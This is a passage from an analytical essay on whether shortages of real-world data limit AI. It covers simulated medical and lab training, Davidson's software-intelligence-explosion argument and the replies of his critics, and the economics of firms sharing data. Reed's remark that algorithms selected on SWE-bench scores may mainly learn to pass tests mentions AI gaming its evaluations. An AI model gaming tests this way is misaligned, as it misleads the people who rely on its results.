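*Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's medical chatbot AMIE learned to interview patients, partly through simulated consultations covering more than 5,000 conditions. One copy of a language model played a patient with a given condition, another played the doctor, and a third criticised the doctor's questions. The doctor then repeated the consultation using that criticism. The improved conversations became training data for the next version, which held further consultations.

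The researchers also had real data, including nearly 99,000 transcripts of visits to American doctors. The transcripts covered too few conditions and contained interruptions, half-finished sentences and references to things that only the people in the room could see. Simulated patients filled the gaps in coverage, but the model that generated them had already learned the textbook description of each illness.

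In the first large test, trained actors held text conversations with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. The conversations covered 159 invented cases. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate. This was a demanding test of medical reasoning, but the doctors weren't used to text chat, and the actors described illnesses from a script.

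Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston teaching hospital, then tried AMIE with real patients and reported the results in 2026. A hundred adults chatted with it before an urgent-care appointment while a supervisor watched, and no supervisor had to stop a conversation. The patients' records eight weeks later showed that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 90% of cases. Specialists who didn't know whether they were judging AMIE's work or the doctors' rated the diagnoses and treatment plans similar in overall quality, but they considered the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

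Much of AMIE's skill evidently carried over. Its plans fell short on practicality, as one would expect from simulated training, since a sensible plan depends partly on which tests the clinic can do this week and what the patient can afford. Invented patients don't supply that information. The trial had only 100 patients, all under supervision, so it couldn't measure rare dangerous errors or whether patients ended up healthier.

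Real users may also fail to benefit from what a model knows. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. Language models of the time, working alone from the full descriptions, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used whatever method they liked. Those consulting the models left out important details or overlooked good suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures, just as tests with polite simulated customers gave a misleading picture of office agents.

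Even hospital software trained on real records has had similar trouble. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied trials of systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and that these systems often fail in use. Data from one hospital can poorly represent another, where staff order different tests and record them at different times.

### Laboratories: more ideas than experiments

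In research, a language model can do part of the scientist's work, but the experiment may still need a physical laboratory. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) compares two systems. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, goes from an idea to a draft paper with no physical step because it studies machine learning. In Google's Co-Scientist, agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, but human experts choose which hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

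Calculations can replace some experiments. In 2023 DeepMind used a neural network and physics simulations to predict 2.2 million crystal structures, which it presented as a huge expansion in the number of known stable materials. According to Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, materials scientists who examined the list found it "mostly junk". Showing that a crystal would be stable under a simulation's assumptions doesn't show that it is new, useful or possible to make.

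Real experiments still need a reliable way to verify their results. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, used robots to mix and heat powders, and an AI system to choose the recipes and interpret X-ray measurements of the products. Its builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The automated analysis had misread some of the X-ray patterns, and many of the products were probably disordered forms of known compounds.

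A more successful case had a simpler measurement. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures, a program checked that the robots could prepare them, and instruments measured how much protein each one produced. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of producing the protein was 40% below the previous best. The experiment involved only one protein, and people still handled some of the supplies.

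Six rounds is very few compared with simulated training, where DeepSeek's model went through 10,400. The laboratory made up for this by testing about 6,000 mixtures in parallel in each round. That approach suits chemistry that finishes within hours.

Scientists' reports suggest that testing is becoming the slow step in research. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI was less helpful in the laboratory. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji found the same imbalance in more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. Reading and writing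 accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

Extra ideas can still help a laboratory with a growing backlog if AI improves the choice of which to test. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a month, one of which usually proves right, gains nothing from another hundred of the same quality. If AI helps it choose ten of which two prove right, it makes discoveries twice as fast with the same equipment. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) expects this benefit where physical experiments remain the slowest step, because AI can compare earlier results with many hypotheses and improve the design of the next test. Codreanu is more cautious, and told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that discovery still depends on tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at".

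### Real data before and after the simulation

Simulation produced useful skills in all four fields. In each field, people had to gather real data to build the simulation and to find out where it was wrong.

| Field | What developers simulated | Real data behind it | Test in the world | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Traffic and rare events | Recorded drives and junction sensors | Crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles | Construction closures on freeways |
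| Robots | Objects, friction and camera views | Recorded scenes and demonstrations | Tasks completed on physical robots | Reliability, and materials that bend |
| Clinics | Patients with known conditions | Transcripts of real visits | Conversations with 100 patients | Practical and affordable plans |
| Laboratories | The stability of crystals | Databases of known materials | Making and measuring the materials | Telling new materials from known ones |

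The shortfalls mostly involve things the builders had left out or never measured, so more practice in the same simulator would not have revealed them. Once someone notices a gap, developers can often add what was missing to the next version, although this may take several attempts, as Waymo's second suspension suggests.

Better methods have reduced the real data needed to train a system, but not the amount needed to show that it is safe. Researchers have cut the human driving needed to teach a simulated car from about 1,250 hours to 30 minutes. A car trained that way would still have to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no more deadly than a human driver.

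## Could a better learning algorithm make the shortage of real-world data unimportant?

One method can now teach a simulated car to drive in a human-like way from 30 minutes of recorded driving. A better learning algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into skill, might save as much data in every other kind of work. People show that efficient learning algorithms are possible, since a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI systems to discover an algorithm at least as good as the human one inside a data centre. His critics doubt that AI systems could find such an algorithm, or make much use of it, without being widely deployed first.

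### How much less data people need

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if the teenager's 16 years of moving around count as training. Waymo's figures fit this estimate only if its simulated miles count. By 2021 the company had simulated 20 billion miles, which would take about 670 million hours at 30 miles an hour, some 7,000 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. It had driven about a thousandth as many real miles, which would take about seven times the 16-year-old's waking hours.

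Patel doubts that the head start people get from evolution explains the gap. By his count, the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. The genome could specify how a brain learns, but it is too small to hold most of what an adult knows. People learn from sight and sound as well as words, but those born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent.

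Today's models might simply be too small, since larger networks learn more from each example. Patel tests this with a formula from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how a language model's prediction error, or loss, depends on its number of weights *N* and training tokens *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

When a developer divides a fixed computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would therefore need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel's figure is about 10. He puts people's advantage in data efficiency at thousands to millions, so on this formula extra size cannot close the gap.

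Prior knowledge partly explains why people can learn a video game with less experience than an algorithm needs. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, keys and monsters in a simple video game, and the time people took to finish it rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Algorithms also differ considerably in how much experience they need. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 descendant of MuZero, beat the human benchmark on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play in each. It learned a model of each game and practised in that model, so it needed less play but more computing. It still did badly at some games with rare rewards.

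### From an efficient algorithm to every job

In the Forethought report, Davidson argues that a company's AI systems working alone would at some point make as much AI research progress as its human researchers working alone. The systems would then set off a software intelligence explosion, which could run inside the data centre because the company does AI research itself. This would produce, among other things, a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. When the company then turned to other jobs, it would need no more data than a human trainee gets, and the data could be just as untidy.

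Skills learned in simulation often carry over poorly, but Davidson argues that this is much less true of learning algorithms than of trained networks. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm that trained it, AlphaZero, can learn both. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for survival on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory.

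These examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but not that it will need little data there. The Transformer learned image recognition from very large collections of images. AlphaZero's method relied on exact rules and a clear winner, and self-play alone worked less well in StarCraft and Diplomacy.

Davidson's other reason is that a company can test whether an algorithm's learning ability transfers to new kinds of task. It could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, try it on accounting software, the game World of Warcraft and old government computer systems, and keep the versions that learn all of them quickly. A few real-world tasks would provide a final check. He points out that evolution never selected for skill at string theory, whereas a company could select for performance on real work from the start. However, evolution did all its testing in the physical world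 and produced an ability that carried over to abstract work, while the company would need transfer in the other direction.

He sees several ways to reach human efficiency and isn't sure that training networks from scratch will be one of them. He is more hopeful about in-context learning, in which a model learns from the material it is given without changing its weights. He expects this to require models that think in internal codes instead of words. Companies might also expand a little real data into a lot of synthetic data, or use many AI researchers in parallel to search for a new approach.

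### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people times four months is 333 years, or about eight 40-year careers. Covering a thousand occupations this way would take a million people.

At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour and 160 working hours a month, the recordings for one job would contain about 1.3 billion words, less than a thousandth of what a leading model trains on. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments, expects such recordings to be too unstructured for current methods, according to Transformer. The plan therefore depends on having the new algorithm first.

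Three hundred years of work by many people at once also differ from one long career. None of the recordings would show how a decision turned out more than four months later. If the web shop's staff recorded from March to June, the AI would not see what the warehouse does in the weeks before Christmas. An event that happens once in 1,000 years of work would have only a 28% chance of appearing. The cameras would capture what people did but often not why. They would also show only the results of the workers' choices, not what would have followed from the different choices an AI might make. Davidson accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who has them.

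Some limits would apply even to a perfect learner. Someone would still have to tell it any facts it couldn't work out by reasoning, though only once. A better algorithm might find a more reliable sign of whether a company is well run, but it could not remove the effect of luck on the company's results.

### Why training data could get harder to improve

Davidson concedes that data would slow a software intelligence explosion in two ways. The first concerns quality. Developers now improve their data by filtering out poor material and paying experts for good demonstrations, which brings the data closer to the best that people can produce. To get better data than that, AI systems would have to make it themselves, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and training their successors on the result. He thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer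 is often easier than solving it, but he thinks it would be slower than drawing on experts.

He calls the other slowdown the "paradigm tax". Models can work with the Transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that an AI system invented last week has no such literature. The bug-fixing agent would have a similar problem if its company switched to a new programming language, since it learned the old one from vast amounts of human code. Models that learn inefficiently would need more than an AI-written description of the technique, so an AI company would have to generate a large and varied set of examples. Until then, AI systems might be worse than people at using their own inventions.

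Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. He is less confident about the period before it. There is plenty of data on coding but little on skills such as choosing which experiment to run, and he thinks this shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

### Would progress still accelerate?

Davidson argues that the slowdowns would delay acceleration but not prevent it, because they would affect every stage about equally. In an example from the Forethought report, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and another month to reach superintelligence. If everything takes 50% longer, the stages last six months and one and a half months, so the second is still a quarter as long as the first.

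A longer series of steps shows what kind of delay this reasoning applies to. Suppose the first step takes four months and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The table gives the length of each step in months.

| Step | No delay | Every step 50% longer | Delay multiplies by 1.5 at each step | Three months added to every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
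| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 3.25 |
| Total, however many steps follow | 8 | 12 | 24 | No limit |

If the first step takes *T* months and each step is *q* times as long as the one before, the total is *T*/(1 − *q*). Making every step 50% longer raises *T* but leaves *q* at one half, so Davidson's conclusion holds. If the delay grows by half at each step, *q* rises to three quarters. If the delay doubled at each step, every step would take eight months and progress would never accelerate. With a fixed wait, such as three months to test each new system in the real world, no step can take less than three months, however fast the research becomes.

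The paradigm tax could grow for a while as new inventions make more of the human literature irrelevant. Better learning methods would reduce the tax, and it would disappear once AI systems could master a technique from a handful of papers. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

The steps might also not get shorter at all. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the evidence on this is shakier than most people realise. Forecasters use *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. One calculation treats computing power for experiments as two-thirds of what research needs. Holding that computing power fixed cuts *r* to about a third of what it would otherwise be, which puts it below 1. Davidson agrees that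 such a limit could block an intelligence explosion, but he counts it as a shortage of computing power and not of data, because researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.

### Experience that nobody has recorded

Reed objects that sample efficiency only helps a company learn more from data it has, and for most work it has none. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching AI to program would take tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other occupations are in that position today. As a small example, he notes that Claude can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

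Davidson can accept most of this, since his plan includes recording people at work once the algorithm exists. Reed's more damaging claim is that AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which algorithm was best, because they would have to judge by laboratory tests. He cites evidence that project maintainers would reject almost half of the code repairs that automatic graders accept on the programming test SWE-bench. An algorithm chosen for its scores on such tests might be good mainly at passing them. He adds that in business and politics, some of the necessary data doesn't exist until people respond to what the AI does.

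Reed also doubts that AI research is as self-contained as Davidson assumes. He told Transformer that it depends on skills such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters, and that much of this knowledge is in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, he would expect the first attempt to learn from the recordings to fail. Delays like this could stretch the process by several years. A software intelligence explosion by definition uses existing hardware, so the chipmaking example applies better to what comes afterwards. Reed's point about experimental judgement applies directly to the explosion, and Davidson partly concedes it.

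Patel supports the critics with evidence from the market for training data. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes job advertisements for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write securities filings and consultants to write market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He also argues that data drives most progress, because open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Collecting a model's answers lets rivals copy its data but not its training methods.

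This is good evidence that today's algorithms generalise poorly, which Davidson accepts. It is weaker evidence of what automated researchers might invent. Patel leaves open whether AI systems that learn inefficiently could solve the remaining research problems, and a reader of the Forethought report suspects they could not. Good judgement about a fast-moving field has to come from a few recent examples, so progress might not accelerate until AI already learns about as efficiently as people. Davidson expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which data are scarce. Without people, he thinks, AI systems could get by through constant testing and a lot of thinking.

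### Would ordinary work come first?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work before it can fully automate research. If so, companies would collect a lot of deployment experience before any software intelligence explosion began.

Their main reason is that research takes more than reasoning. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job need abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. An AI system able to do all of this could probably do most other jobs too. The example fits AI research less well, because that work takes place mostly on computers, but it also includes long projects and coordination with other people.

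They also doubt that extra thinking could make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number *σ*, the elasticity of substitution. If *K* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is research effort, a standard formula for research output is

*Y* = [*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Erdil and Barnett take *σ* = 0.7 from an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes *ρ* about −0.43. Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1 and matter equally, so that *a* is one half. If *L* then grows without limit while *K* stays fixed, *Y* approaches a limit of 0.5^(1/−0.43), or about 5, so even a million researchers would speed up research at most fivefold. If *σ* were 1 or more, there would be no such limit. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of *σ* for AI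 research, so the manufacturing figure is a reason for caution but doesn't establish that AI research has this limit.

Companies may also deploy AI early to make money. Epoch AI estimates that research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and that employers spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. A company that wants revenue therefore has good reason to automate ordinary work, though one that believed it was close to an intelligence explosion might still put research first.

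### Would companies share their data?

Recording people at work requires their employers' permission. Davidson notes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. A firm's records may be what keeps it ahead of its competitors, and those competitors could end up using an AI trained on the records.

He expects money to overcome much of this reluctance. An AI company could use the records across the whole economy, so it could pay a firm more than the firm would ever have earned from them, perhaps in shares. But some owners might hold out for more. The Forethought report illustrates this with a sandwich industry of three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese:

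| Firms that sell their data | Industry's yearly profit | Each firm that sells | Each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | – | $1 |
| Two | $5 | $0.50 | $4 |
| All three | $9 | $3 | – |

Everybody gains if all three firms sell and share the profit equally. But each firm could then get $4 by being the only one to refuse, and the industry's $9 isn't enough to give all three that much. If two firms expect the third to refuse, they won't sell, because selling would leave each of them with $0.50 instead of $1. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this example is.

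Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a system on one firm's records and uses it only there. This would protect the firm's advantage, and it suits contingent information, which is often useful only to the firm it comes from. The AI would learn more slowly than if it could combine many firms' records. Firms might also distrust the AI company, and employees might refuse to train their replacements. Still, once one firm in a competitive industry adopts AI, its rivals will find it hard not to. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of the explosion. His guess excludes much of health care, education and government, where competition is weaker.

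Reed thinks the owners of data have more power than they realise, and that Europe's industrial records could give it some influence over AI. He also suggests that AI companies could avoid negotiating with these owners by running businesses themselves, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras. This would be expensive and would still be a form of deployment.

### What agents learn during a long task

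Current agents already improve while they work, as they did on the 134 long tasks in ByteDance's *EdgeBench*. The tasks include research problems, large software projects and games, and would take human experts an average of 57 hours. The agents learn in context, without any change to their weights, so they can keep what they learn only in the text they can still see and the files they save.

The S-shaped curve that describes the agents' average scores is also useful for prediction. When the researchers fitted it to the first six and a half hours, it matched the rest to within about a point out of 100. The researchers' explanation is that every solved part of a task helps with the unsolved parts. If *x* is the share of the attainable score that an agent has reached after time *t*, then

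d*x*/d(log *t*) = *βx*(1 − *x*)

Progress is slow at first, when the agent has little to build on, and slow again at the end, when little is left to solve. Because of the logarithm, each further gain takes a multiple of the time already spent. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. The curve is smooth only on average, since single tasks show long plateaus and sudden jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the overall pattern.

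Some of this improvement could be luck, because an agent that makes more attempts has more chances to hit on a good one. To check, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks for the same total of 12 hours, either continuously or in six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0, while the best of the six shorter runs averaged 36.1, so the agent was evidently learning from its earlier work.

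Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where models had similar scores on their first attempt, about 7 points on average, the amount a model gained in two hours grew about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Across the best models, the gain doubled about every three months. This supports Davidson's hopes about in-context learning, but the trend can't continue for long on a test with a maximum of 100 points. Similar first scores also don't guarantee similar knowledge, so some of the faster learning may come from what newer models already knew.

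These results may not apply to deployment. In one task, an agent had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. A program scored each version by comparing it with the published results. A client would not read 224 drafts, and usually has no finished version to check them against. For office work, *EdgeBench* imitated a client's reviews with rubrics and several rounds of comments, but no client was involved. The paper therefore shows that agents are getting better at using frequent, informative feedback, but not how well they learn from feedback that is rare, late or affected by luck, or whether they carry what they learn from one job to the next.

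### Where the two sides part

Both sides expect AI to need new discoveries before it can learn as generally as people do, and both expect some real-world experiments to remain slow. An AI system might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing, as Transformer notes. The two sides disagree mainly about timing, because they answer a few earlier questions differently. Davidson's side thinks the world could start to change within months of AI taking over its own research, while the critics think it could take five years, 20 years or longer.

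| Question | Davidson's answer | Critics' answer | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI take over AI research before it learns efficiently? | Yes, through numbers, speed and constant checking | Research judgement depends on experience that nobody has recorded | AI systems' progress, without human help, on methods newer than their training data |
| Would research keep accelerating on fixed hardware? | Probably | Experiments would hold it back | Giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets |
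| Can mostly digital tests pick out an algorithm that works elsewhere? | Yes, with a few real tasks as a check | Only with a wide range of real problems | Trying a finished algorithm in unfamiliar workplaces |
| Would firms supply their data quickly? | Yes, in competitive industries | Owners have power and reasons to wait | The terms of actual data deals |

A laboratory could start on the question about digital tests now by developing a learning algorithm using only coding, mathematics and games, and then stop changing the algorithm. The system could then train at a hospital's admissions desk, an accountant's office and a warehouse, with the same few weeks of instruction and practice as a new employee in each. If it learned about as fast as the new employees did, Davidson's case would be much stronger. If it learned well only in the accountant's office, where the work is mostly digital, the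 result would favour Reed.
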